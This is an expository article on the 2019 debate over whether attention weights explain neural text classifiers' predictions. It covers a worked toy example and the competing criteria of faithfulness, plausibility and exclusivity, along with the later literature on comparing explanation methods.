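# Exclusivity, faithfulness and plausibility: the criteria in dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output

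## Attention weights and the claim that they explain

Attention is a component of neural networks that takes a list of vectors, such as one for each word of a text, and returns their weighted average. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language, adopted attention in the mid-2010s because it improved their models. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, name machine translation, parsing, reading comprehension and language modelling among the tasks that benefited.

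Researchers soon began to present attention weights as explanations of their models' predictions. Most of the numbers a neural network computes from a text are hard to interpret, but attention weights seem easier to read because there is one for each word, and a large weight seems to mark a word that mattered. The model also produces them with every prediction, so they take no extra work to obtain. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace concluded that attention weights mostly fail to explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on what one demands of an explanation. People have demanded that it be accurate about the model, that it be the only one available, that the output depend on whatever it cites, and that it convince its readers. Judging attention weights by any of these demands requires knowing what the weights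 are and what a reader infers from them.

### The classifier

Most of the 2019 experiments used a small network that classifies text with one layer of attention. Suppose such a network must classify the film review "slow plot, brilliant acting" as favourable or unfavourable.

The network first looks up a vector for each word, which is the same wherever the word occurs. An encoder then reads these vectors in order and produces a second vector for each position, called the hidden state. The usual encoder in 2019 was a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the text once in each direction and keeps a running memory as it goes. The hidden state at "acting" therefore holds traces of "brilliant" and of the words before it. The symbol $h_t$ denotes the hidden state at position $t$, where $t$ runs from 1 to $T$, the number of words (here $T = 4$).

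The attention layer gives each hidden state a score and converts the scores to weights. In the form that Serrano and Smith use,

$$u_t = \tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad s_t = c^\top u_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(s_j)}.$$

The network learns the matrix $W$ and the vectors $b$ and $c$ in training. The function tanh maps every entry of its argument into the range from −1 to 1, so $u_t$ is a transformed copy of the hidden state. Multiplying $u_t$ by $c$ gives a single number, the score $s_t$. The last formula, the softmax, exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so every weight $\alpha_t$ is positive and the weights sum to one. A score one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight. Where the task includes a question about the text, the score also depends on a vector that encodes the question, so the same text can receive different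 weights for different questions.

What remains is an average and a decision:

$$d = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad z = \theta^\top d, \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The vector $d$ stands for the whole review, $\theta$ is another learned vector, and $\hat{y}$ is the probability that the review is favourable. (Real classifiers usually add a constant to $z$, and those with more than two categories use a softmax at this point as well.)

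The following numbers are invented. The hidden states have two entries, where real ones have a hundred or more, and $\theta = (2, -2)$, so the first entry counts in favor of the film and the second against it.

| Word | Score $s_t$ | $\exp(s_t)$ | Weight $\alpha_t$ | Hidden state $h_t$ | Contribution to $z$, $\alpha_t\,\theta^\top h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.155 | (0.2, 1.5) | −0.40 |
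| plot | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.057 | (0.4, 0.8) | −0.05 |
| brilliant | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.694 | (2.0, 0.1) | 2.64 |
| acting | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.094 | (1.8, 0.2) | 0.30 |

The contributions add up to $z = 2.49$, which gives $\hat{y} = 0.92$. The classifier calls the review favourable.

### The heatmap and what readers infer from it

An attention heatmap shows the text with each word shaded by its weight. In a heatmap of this review, "brilliant" is dark, "slow" is faint, and the other two words are almost white. The contrast is sharper in longer texts. The film reviews that Wiegreffe and Pinter took from the IMDb collection average 179 tokens (words and punctuation marks), so equal weights would be about 0.006 each, and a word with a weight of 0.1 stands out.

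People wanted such displays for practical reasons. Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) recalled what drew them to the subject in *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a talk they gave together after the dispute. Jain had wanted to help curators find the relevant part of a document, such as the passage in a trial report on whether one treatment works better than another. Wiegreffe had worked on medical coding, where someone has to check that each code fits the hospital note, for example that a note mentioning a fall at home has the code for home accidents.

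A reader who looks at the shaded review will conclude something like "the model classified this as favourable because of the word 'brilliant'", which combines three separate claims.

The weight on "brilliant" is large, at 0.694 in the table. But that weight belongs to a hidden state, while the heatmap shades a word. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a piece for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter suppose that the hidden state at "movie" comes 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". A high weight on that hidden state would then be poor evidence that the word "movie" mattered, or that it alone did.

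Saying that the word "brilliant" influenced the output is a claim about cause and effect, which the weight alone does not establish. Serrano and Smith point out that the usual reading presumes an item with a higher weight was more important to the output than one with a lower weight. In the formulas above, though, a hidden state contributes its weight multiplied by $\theta^\top h_t$, and the heatmap shows only the weight. "Slow" has the second-largest weight in the review and pushes the verdict towards "unfavourable", but a reader of a one-colour heatmap could fairly take it for a minor reason why the classifier liked the film. A heavily weighted state would appear dark on the heatmap but contribute almost nothing if $\theta^\top h_t$ were near zero.

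The claim that "brilliant" is the reason for the verdict goes further than saying the word influenced it. It suggests that the shaded word accounts for the output, that a quite different shading would have been wrong, and perhaps that the network used the word as a person would, as praise. The arithmetic provides no evidence about that last suggestion. The same classifier might respond in the same way to "a brilliant cast, wasted", and the heatmap of this review would look the same if it did.

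### Four criteria and two measures

The rest of the dispute is about how much a heatmap of attention weights must show to count as an explanation, and four terms recur in it. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is accurate about the model. Exclusivity requires that no substantially different explanation account for the same output equally well. Causal necessity means that the output would have been different without the factor the explanation cites.

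An attention heatmap can highlight a hidden state that mattered without being exclusive, as a review of four words shows. Setting the weight on "brilliant" to zero and scaling up the other three until they sum to one lowers the probability $\hat{y}$ from 0.92 to 0.38. This flips the verdict, so the hidden state at "brilliant" was necessary for it. If the original weights of "brilliant" and "acting" are swapped instead, "acting" becomes dark on the heatmap and "brilliant" faint, yet $\hat{y}$ is still 0.89. The original heatmap therefore fails for someone who requires exclusivity, since a very different one goes with nearly the same output, but it satisfies someone who asks only whether the highlighted state mattered. The swap has little effect on $\hat{y}$ because the two hidden states are alike. In a real network, they could easily be alike because the encoder had carried information about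 "brilliant" one position along, so the network may still rely on much the same information after the swap.

Experiments of this kind need a way to measure how far the output moved and how far the weights moved. The 2019 papers on both sides used total variation distance (TVD) for the output. For two output distributions $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ over the categories $i$,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|.$$

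Total variation distance (TVD) runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no outcome has a nonzero probability in both. Before the swap, the classifier gave favourable a probability of 0.92 and unfavourable 0.08. Afterwards it gave them 0.89 and 0.11, so the TVD is ½(0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03. Deleting "brilliant" gives a TVD of 0.54.

For the weights they used Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each of two weight distributions with their average $\bar{\alpha} = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)/2$:

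$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}], \qquad \mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

In the swap, "slow" and "plot" keep their weights and add nothing to the JSD. The other two words exchange weights of 0.694 and 0.094, so each has an average weight of 0.394. Both KL terms therefore equal 0.694 ln(0.694/0.394) + 0.094 ln(0.094/0.394), or about 0.26, and so does the JSD. The maximum is ln 2, about 0.69, which two distributions reach when no word has weight in both. The swap thus changes the output by 0.03 in TVD while moving the weights more than a third of the way to the maximum JSD. Jain and Wallace were looking for this pattern of high JSD and low TVD.

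### The order of events in 2019

Before 2019, few people asked whether authors were right to trust the heatmaps. Serrano and Smith cite papers that used attention weights to explain and debug a system's decisions, and others that used them to identify important traits of a dataset. They add that research into what information the weights actually provide was only beginning.

Jain and Wallace put *Attention is not Explanation* online in February 2019. They compared attention weights with other measures of word importance, then altered the weights to see whether predictions changed. According to *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, the weights agreed poorly with the other measures, and altering them seldom changed the predictions. Yuval Pinter replied in a Medium post with an early version of the argument he was developing with Sarah Wiegreffe.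 Jain answered with a post of his own, and he and Wallace then uploaded a revised paper that dealt with some of the objections. Wiegreffe and Pinter's formal reply addresses this revised version.

Serrano and Smith published in June and describe their work as independent of Jain and Wallace's and contemporaneous with it. They set attention an easier test, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states that the attention layer receives, and leaving aside what the encoder had done to the words beforehand. They found that the weights are a noisy guide. Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper came out in August, with new experiments as well as the argument from the blog post.

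The dispute was friendlier than the titles suggest. Jain and Wiegreffe later wrote a paper together, and by the time of their 2023 talk they agreed on a good deal. Bibal and colleagues found a large literature in which papers often did not cite work outside their own area. As late as July 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still called it contested whether attention weights are evidence of how a model works. Researchers also still offer attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which statutes bear on a legal case, offers its attention weights over the sentences of the case as an explanation, and cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply in defence of doing so. It also tests the second claim above by checking whether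 the predictions change when the top-weighted sentences are removed.

### Transformers

Today's language models are transformers, which have no single set of attention weights to shade. A transformer has many layers, each with several units called heads that work in parallel. In each head, every position computes its own weights over other positions. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, which has 40 layers of 40 heads, produces about 160,000 separate weight distributions for an input of 100 tokens. Anyone who wants one heatmap must choose among these or combine them. A common shortcut for BERT, an early transformer, averages over the heads of the last layer and keeps only the weights computed at a special marker in the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attention rollout as one of two standard methods. Rollout averages each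 layer's table of weights with the identity matrix, to allow for the copy of each vector that a transformer passes on unchanged, and then multiplies the results together through all the layers. People still read the weights directly, however. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who sees a head attend from "Labradoodle" to "dog" and concludes that the head captures the relation between a kind and its category.

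## What each side meant by "explanation"

Neither side in 2019 formally defined "explanation", so readers have to infer from each side's wording, tests and citations what it would have accepted as one.

### The critics' definitions

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, start from the assumption behind attention heatmaps that the words with high weights are "responsible for" the output. As far as they knew, nobody had formally checked this, and they note in a footnote that one of them had earlier presented attention as a source of interpretability. They ask whether the weights show why a model made its prediction, and they call an explanation that does so faithful.

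Jain and Wallace's opening example shows that they use "responsible" in a strong sense. A classifier gives a film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heatmap singles out "waste". They find other attention weights that single out "was", and the classifier, with everything else unchanged, still returns 0.01. They write that the two words "cannot simultaneously be responsible". This follows if "responsible" means primarily responsible, since at most one word can be the primary reason, and the surrounding text suggests that they meant this. It does not follow in the ordinary sense of the word, in which two people who push a car together are both responsible for moving it.

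Jain and Wallace reason that if attention weights gave faithful explanations, they should agree with other measures of how much a word matters, such as gradients (how fast the output changes with small changes to the input) and leave-one-out scores (how much the output changes when the word is deleted). Different weights should also produce correspondingly different predictions. Where they do not, Jain and Wallace regard the different weights as "equally plausible" explanations, meaning that the new weights have as good a claim to be the explanation as the old ones. They did not ask readers whether either set of weights convinced them.

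For Serrano and Smith, an interpretable model has to suggest explanations that both make sense to people and give the true reasons for its decision. The decision need not be right, so a model that misclassifies a review is still interpretable if one can find out accurately why it did so.

Serrano and Smith's experiments test only whether attention gives the model's true reasons. In a correct ranking of the hidden states, they say, the top items would be the smallest set whose removal changes the decision. Jain and Wallace have no such standard, and they warn that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not "ground truth". Serrano and Smith's standard is hard to apply because finding the smallest set for certain means trying every subset, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of items. They instead compare the attention ranking with three others: random order, order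 by gradient, and order by gradient multiplied by weight. If removing items in another order repeatedly changes the decision with fewer removals, the attention ranking is a poor one.

### Four earlier papers

In a section of their reply on definitions, Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. They cite four earlier papers to argue that Jain and Wallace's demand is only one of several legitimate demands, though the papers support this argument to different degrees.

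Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which concerns whatever else one can learn from a trained model. Post-hoc interpretations include captions, pictures and lists of similar cases, even if none of these reveals the mechanism. He divided transparency into several levels. A model is simulatable if a person could work through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation.

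Wiegreffe and Pinter place attention weights under decomposability because the weights are a part of the model that people can understand, and so can sensibly be treated as providing partial transparency. They place Jain and Wallace's demand nearer to simulatability, which concerns the model as a whole. Neither placement fits perfectly. Lipton also requires a decomposable model to have inputs that people can interpret individually, but the inputs to an attention layer are hidden states, not words. Nobody could work through a recurrent network of realistic size by hand, so it fails simulatability regardless of its attention weights, and Jain and Wallace cannot have been testing for that.

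Rudin (2018) contrasts interpretable models with explained ones in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An interpretable model is one that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules. An explained model is a black box paired with a second model that imitates most of its behaviour. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who cite her paper under an earlier title, take from it the idea that an explanation is a plausible but not necessarily faithful reconstruction of the decision process. Rudin does think such explanations are unfaithful, but she gives this as a reason to stop relying on them for high-stakes decisions.

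Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her data, so a second model could match the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race, but that rule would be a false account of what the first model computes. Rudin wants people to call such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" and to drop the word "explanation", which makes her an odd authority for a permissive definition.

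Attention weights do not fit Rudin's category of explanation, because they are part of the model's own computation, not a second model. She still criticises attention maps. In her example from image recognition, the map offered as evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map offered as evidence that it shows a transverse flute. Either map shows which part of the picture the network drew on, but not what it did with that part.

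The permissive definition has better support in Riedl (2019), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. Riedl writes about people without technical training who have to work with robots and other automated agents. He says that when people explain their own actions, they do not know which neural events produced them. They offer a rationale, a story that plausibly justifies the action, and listeners accept it while knowing that it is not strictly accurate. Riedl proposes that machines do the same, using a second neural network to translate the agent's internal state into the kind of sentence a person doing the same task would have given. The aim is to help users who see a robot do something odd understand it well enough to correct it or seek compensation.

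Riedl's listeners, though, know that a rationale is approximate, whereas the readers Jain and Wallace worry about take a heatmap as a report on the model. Riedl calls rationales "probably only one part of the solution", because an operator who wants more detail cannot get it from them, and he leaves open how incorrect rationales would affect trust.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They argue that people need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system, as with safety or fairness, and that different applications may have different needs. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite them to caution against using one test everywhere without saying what the task requires.

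Doshi-Velez and Kim also sort evaluations by how far they involve people. Experts can use the explanation in the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Lay people can do a simplified task. Or researchers can use no people and measure a formal stand-in for the explanation's quality. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that their tests involve no people, and the same is true of Jain and Wallace's. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in, though they also allow them for methods that are not yet mature. Neither 2019 paper reports such a validation, though Wiegreffe and Pinter list a human evaluation as future work.

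They take up two rows in the table below because they judge attention separately under each of their two senses.

| Authors | What an explanation must do | Test this implies | Verdict on attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and Wallace | Show why the model gave its output, by picking out the inputs responsible | Compare the weights with other importance scores; change the weights and see whether the output changes | Mostly fail with recurrent encoders, do better with a simple averaging encoder |
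| Serrano and Smith | Make sense to people and give the true reasons | Remove hidden states in order of weight until the decision changes | A noisy guide, and no justification for a decision |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter, plausible sense | Give people a convincing account, accurate or not | Ask people to judge the heatmaps | Untested in 2019, and the critics' results do not count against it |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter, faithful sense | Show how the model gets from inputs to output | Check that the model needs attention at all; train a rival model; reuse the weights in a simpler model | Depends on the task |

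### What each side concedes

Wiegreffe and Pinter find the experiments showing that attention weights correlate poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores convincing. They also grant that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement if explanation means human understanding of how a model gets from inputs to outputs. They reason that if a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, studying the weights does not show how the inputs led to the output. They therefore trained rival models of their own.

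Wiegreffe and Pinter are more explicit in the slides for their conference talk, where they list exclusive explanations under faithful explainability and say that if trained models can vary in their attention while making similar predictions, the weights "might be bad for explanation". This seems to conflict with their paper's claim that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". That claim makes most sense if it is about plausible explanations, since several of those can be good at once.

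Jain and Wallace admit that their search for rival weights may only be finding other good explanations. The original weights would then give a sufficient rationale, one that cites enough to support the prediction without listing everything that would have supported it. Jain and Wallace call this acceptable in some scenarios and problematic in others. To use an example from Serrano and Smith, a question posted on Yahoo Answers may contain several sentences that signal "sports", any one of which is enough to classify it correctly. Someone checking the label needs only one of those sentences, but someone who wants to know what would have changed the label needs all of them, because deleting the highlighted one would leave the others in place. Jain and Wallace would prefer a model that highlights every plausible explanation, but they accept that it can be reasonable to settle for a sufficient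 one. They did not test whether the heavily weighted words would have been enough by themselves.

They also admit that it is subjective how strongly attention should correlate with other measures before anyone relies on it. Their most important concession is that the rival weights might be unlikely under the model's own attention layer, meaning the model might never have produced them.

### Whether the dispute is only verbal

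If the two sides merely used one word in different senses, their disagreement would disappear once everyone fixed a single sense.

Wiegreffe and Pinter say that if an explanation is a plausible story, as in Riedl, the argument against attention fails, because a second story does not make the first one false or meaningless, and only human judges can test whether a story is plausible. Jain and Wallace have little reason to object, since they were asking about faithfulness, but they might still disagree about what the people who published heatmaps had been offering. Jain and Wallace quote a typical statement from 2016 that attention is an important way to "explain the workings of neural models". Someone who claims that much cannot fall back on Riedl's definition when the heatmap turns out to be inaccurate.

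If an explanation is a view of one understandable part of the model, the two sides' positions are compatible. Both agree that the model uses the weights and that the weights belong to hidden states, not words. Jain and Wallace suspect that the mismatch between hidden states and words explains their results, because the encoder may entangle the words before attention is applied. They object to displaying the weights over the words, while Wiegreffe and Pinter defend the weights themselves.

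The remaining question of fact is how much a weight on a hidden state reveals about the word at that position. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights from a trained LSTM to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation, and it did better with them than with weights it learned itself. This result need not conflict with the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found, because weights can be a good guide to which words matter for a task even if they are a poor guide to which words mattered to the LSTM in a particular case.

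Finally, suppose that an explanation must describe how this model got from this input to this output. The two sides then disagree about substance as well as terminology, because they have different standards for a rival explanation. Jain and Wallace count any set of weights that they can insert by hand while keeping the change in output within a small tolerance, which for text classification is a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter count only weights that a trained model computes, using one set of parameters for all texts.

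The four-word review "slow plot, brilliant acting" shows the difference. Swapping the weights of "brilliant" and "acting" barely changed the output, so with a tolerance a little wider than 0.01, Jain and Wallace would count the swapped weights as a rival explanation. But to produce those weights, an attention layer would have to score the hidden state at "acting" two points above the one at "brilliant". The two states are nearly the same, so the layer would have to react very strongly to small differences, and it would also have to score every other review. Wiegreffe and Pinter would not accept the swapped weights as a rival until somebody had trained a model with such a layer.

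Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that training adjusts the attention layer and the rest of the network together, so weights inserted by hand belong to a combination that nobody trained. They also find it unsurprising that a search can find different weights that give the same output, since a long review has one weight per token to adjust and only one output number to preserve. A defender of Jain and Wallace could reply that the weights matter only if changing them changes the output, and that this can be tested even with weights the trained model would never produce.

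Each argument seems right about a different question. Weights inserted by hand are good evidence about whether these particular weights controlled the output, but poor evidence about whether a model could have produced the same output with different attention weights of its own.

Even under this last definition, the two papers' conclusions are closer than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models with very different attention weights from the originals but nearly the same predictions. They conclude that Jain and Wallace exaggerated a real effect, and that anyone hoping to find "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights should pause. Jain and Wallace report an exception to their own rule, which is that when a classifier predicted diabetes from a hospital note, very different weights usually changed the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly deny that the evidence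 supported a general conclusion. Their title rejects a refutation of attention as explanation, which is a weaker claim than saying that attention is explanation.

### How the later literature divides

Bibal and colleagues limited their 2022 survey to later work that explicitly builds on these two papers. They grouped that work by type of contribution, and the definition of explanation is only one of several themes. Some papers add evidence against attention as an explanation, some analyse why it fails, and some compare tasks. Others criticise how researchers evaluate explanations, bring in human judges, or try to turn attention into a better explanation. The survey's overview table lists 28 works, nine of which include a transformer. Text classification is the most common task.

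Some of this work undermines what the two sides had agreed on. Bibal and colleagues report that Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with five established explanation methods and found only slight agreement among any of them. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should not judge an explanation by its agreement with other methods. If they are right, the poor correlations that Wiegreffe and Pinter found convincing are weak evidence about attention in particular.

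Later papers still disagreed about whether changing attention weights by hand is a valid test of faithfulness. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights of LSTM classifiers, saw little change in the outputs, and concluded that the weights were not faithful. They also judged the weights implausible, because on several datasets much of the weight went to punctuation. Ju and colleagues (2021) objected, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had, that a model with altered weights is no longer a trained model, so the result of altering them is meaningless. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) attributed the disagreement to different assumptions about what faithfulness requires.

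The answer may also vary with the task, even under the same definition. Bibal and colleagues describe a study by Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who found that attention over a single text, as in sentiment classification, behaves like a simple gate, and that its weights do not explain the model's reasoning. In tasks that involve a second text, such as translation, altering the weights seriously damaged performance. Clark and colleagues (2019) instead looked for regularities in BERT's attention across many inputs, such as heads that link verbs to their direct objects. Bibal and colleagues accept this as a global explanation, an account of how a model behaves in general, and point out that the 2019 dispute was mostly about single predictions.

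Grimsley and colleagues (2020) take the most radical position in the survey. They argue that nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the network, so any attempt to treat attention as a causal explanation will fail by design. They suggest non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones. Accepting this would mean giving up the word "responsible" and most of the 2019 experiments. Liu and colleagues (2020) thought the whole debate was premature because the field had no good definition of explanation or way to evaluate one.

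Bibal and colleagues want explanations that are both faithful and plausible. One approach they favour is supervised attention, which trains a model to put its weight on the words that people have marked as important. That should make heatmaps more convincing, but it does not ensure that they are accurate. Bibal and colleagues cite work showing that plausible heatmaps can hide what a model relies on. They recommend measuring faithfulness separately and as a matter of degree, and they consider it an open question how to do so.

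## Faithfulness: accuracy about how the model reached its output

Jain and Wallace asked whether attention weights are faithful, but they had no general account of how to tell. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) took up that question and defined a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. In a neural network, "reasoning process" can only mean the computation that leads from input to output. They concede that the definition rests on intuition, because nobody has settled what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. Researchers had therefore devised their own tests, often a new one for each paper.

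Being part of the model does not by itself make attention weights a faithful explanation of its output. Some researchers had called models with attention inherently interpretable, but Jacovi and Goldberg reply that this is only a claim, and that researchers should check it with the same tests they apply to any other explanation.

### Fidelity, robustness and usefulness

Researchers have often measured something easier than faithfulness. One substitute is fidelity, the share of cases in which an explanation that can make predictions, such as a short list of rules, gives the same output as the model. A heatmap cannot make predictions, so Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed giving people the input and the explanation and having them guess the model's output. An explanation can score high on either measure and still be wrong about how the model reached its output. For example, Rudin's rule based on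 race would match many predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history.

Robustness means that an explanation stays nearly the same when the input changes slightly. A method that always highlighted the first word of a text would be very robust but reveal nothing about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg add that robustness is hard to measure for language, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount as the brightness of a pixel can.

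An explanation is useful if people do better at some task when they have it. Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary system to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The system shades random content words when its classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the first kind of heatmap more convincing, so they trust the classifier more often when it is right and make better decisions. Yet every heatmap is unfaithful, because the shaded text had nothing to do with the output. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also separates these properties, calling them faithfulness, plausibility and utility, and concludes that no single measure is sufficient for all tasks.

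Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules for testing faithfulness follow from this separation. Researchers should not ask people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also should not test faithfulness against the task's correct answers, because an explanation of a wrong prediction should be as accurate as an explanation of a right one.

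### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg traced the existing tests of faithfulness to three assumptions about models and their reasoning. They did not endorse the assumptions and left debate over their merits to later work. Each assumption has fairly simple counterexamples.

Under the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that a method of explanation is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. It also follows that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own, which is the fidelity requirement.

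Suppose two programs decide whether a positive whole number is divisible by nine. One divides by nine and checks the remainder. The other adds up the digits, repeats this until one digit is left, and checks whether that digit is nine. The programs always agree, but they work differently, so an accurate explanation of one would be false of the other. Under the first corollary, a method that explained both programs accurately would count as unfaithful because its explanations differed.

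Jacovi and Goldberg classify Wiegreffe and Pinter's main experiment as relying on the assumption that models with the same outputs work the same way, because it involved training a second model to copy the first one's outputs with different attention weights. If the assumption holds, a successful copy is evidence against attention as a faithful explanation. Otherwise, the two models may have worked differently, and each set of weights may accurately reflect how its own model works.

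The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs.

A classifier of film reviews might first look for a score such as "9/10" and follow it, counting words of praise only if it finds no score. It would call both "Brilliant acting, 9/10" and "Brilliant acting" favourable, but for different reasons. An accurate heatmap would shade the score in the first review and "brilliant" in the second. Under the corollary, this difference would count against the heatmap.

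Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's experiments under the prediction assumption, because the alternative weights are applied to the same text and produce nearly the same output. The assumption's corollary fits these experiments only loosely, because it concerns explanations that a method actually gives and, as Wiegreffe and Pinter objected, the attention layer never produced those weights.

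The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. It implies that heatmaps can be faithful under certain circumstances. Heatmaps depend on an assumption like this because they give each word one shade, whatever the other words are.

Negation breaks the second part of the assumption. Suppose a classifier gives a text a 0.8 probability of being favourable if it reads "not bad", 0.1 if it reads "bad", 0.3 if it reads "not" and 0.5 if it is empty. Adding "not" raises the probability by 0.7 if "bad" is present and lowers it by 0.2 if "bad" is absent, so no single shade for "not" is correct. In a classifier with one attention layer, the assumption does hold for the hidden states in the last step as long as the weights stay fixed, because the score $z$ is then a sum of separate contributions, one for each state.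 It generally fails for the words, because the LSTM has already mixed information from different words into each state.

### Agreement with other methods

Jain and Wallace's other test, which compared attention with gradients and leave-one-out scores, does not rely directly on any of these assumptions. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely two rankings agreed.

Tau is the number of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

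In the earlier review "slow plot, brilliant acting", removing each hidden state in turn and scaling up the remaining weights changes the classifier's output by 0.54 for "brilliant", 0.045 for "slow", 0.013 for "plot" and 0.005 for "acting". From highest to lowest attention weight, the words are "brilliant", "slow", "acting" and "plot". Five of the six pairs are in the same order in both rankings, all except "plot" and "acting", so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

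Jain and Wallace tested the effect of each word by deleting it from the text and running the whole network again. They also computed gradients with the attention weights held fixed, so the gradients measured how the prediction responds to a word when attention does not change. They ran both tests on an LSTM and on an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately, so its hidden states contain no information about other words. The table gives the mean tau for some of their tasks, with two figures where they reported two classes.

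| Task | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Questions about CNN news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
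| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Across all the tasks, the correlation between attention weights and gradients ran from 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging encoder. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.08 means that the two rankings agree on about 54 per cent of word pairs, where chance would give 50. A tau of 0.47 means they agree on about 74 per cent, and 0.84 means 92 per cent. The gap between the encoders fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the LSTM's correlations were lower because it mixes information from different words.

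Jain and Wallace considered whether tau understated how well attention agreed with the other methods. A long review contains many words that hardly matter, and two good methods could order those words differently. But this should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and on average those two agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, except on one dataset of sentence pairs. Jain and Wallace accepted that attention might still agree with the other methods about the few most important words. It is hard to decide how many words to include in that comparison.

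Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted this part of the case against attention and concentrated on the rest. They note in summarizing it that gradients and leave-one-out scores are well-grounded and correlate well with each other. If the two rankings disagreed, attention could hardly be expected to match both, so the test would show little.

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested whether the agreement holds more widely, applying five newer methods to an LSTM classifier and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on five datasets. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the text. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a reference input. The other two methods approximate SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction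 among the words. One builds on Integrated Gradients and the other on DeepLIFT.

On DistilBERT, attention correlated weakly with the other methods, at 0.05 to 0.27, but most of the other methods correlated just as weakly with one another. LIME and DeepLIFT correlated with each other at 0.003 to 0.15. Even the two approximations of SHAP, which aim at the same quantity, correlated at only 0.04 to 0.18. The exceptions were the correlations between each SHAP approximation and the method it builds on, at 0.39 to 0.60.

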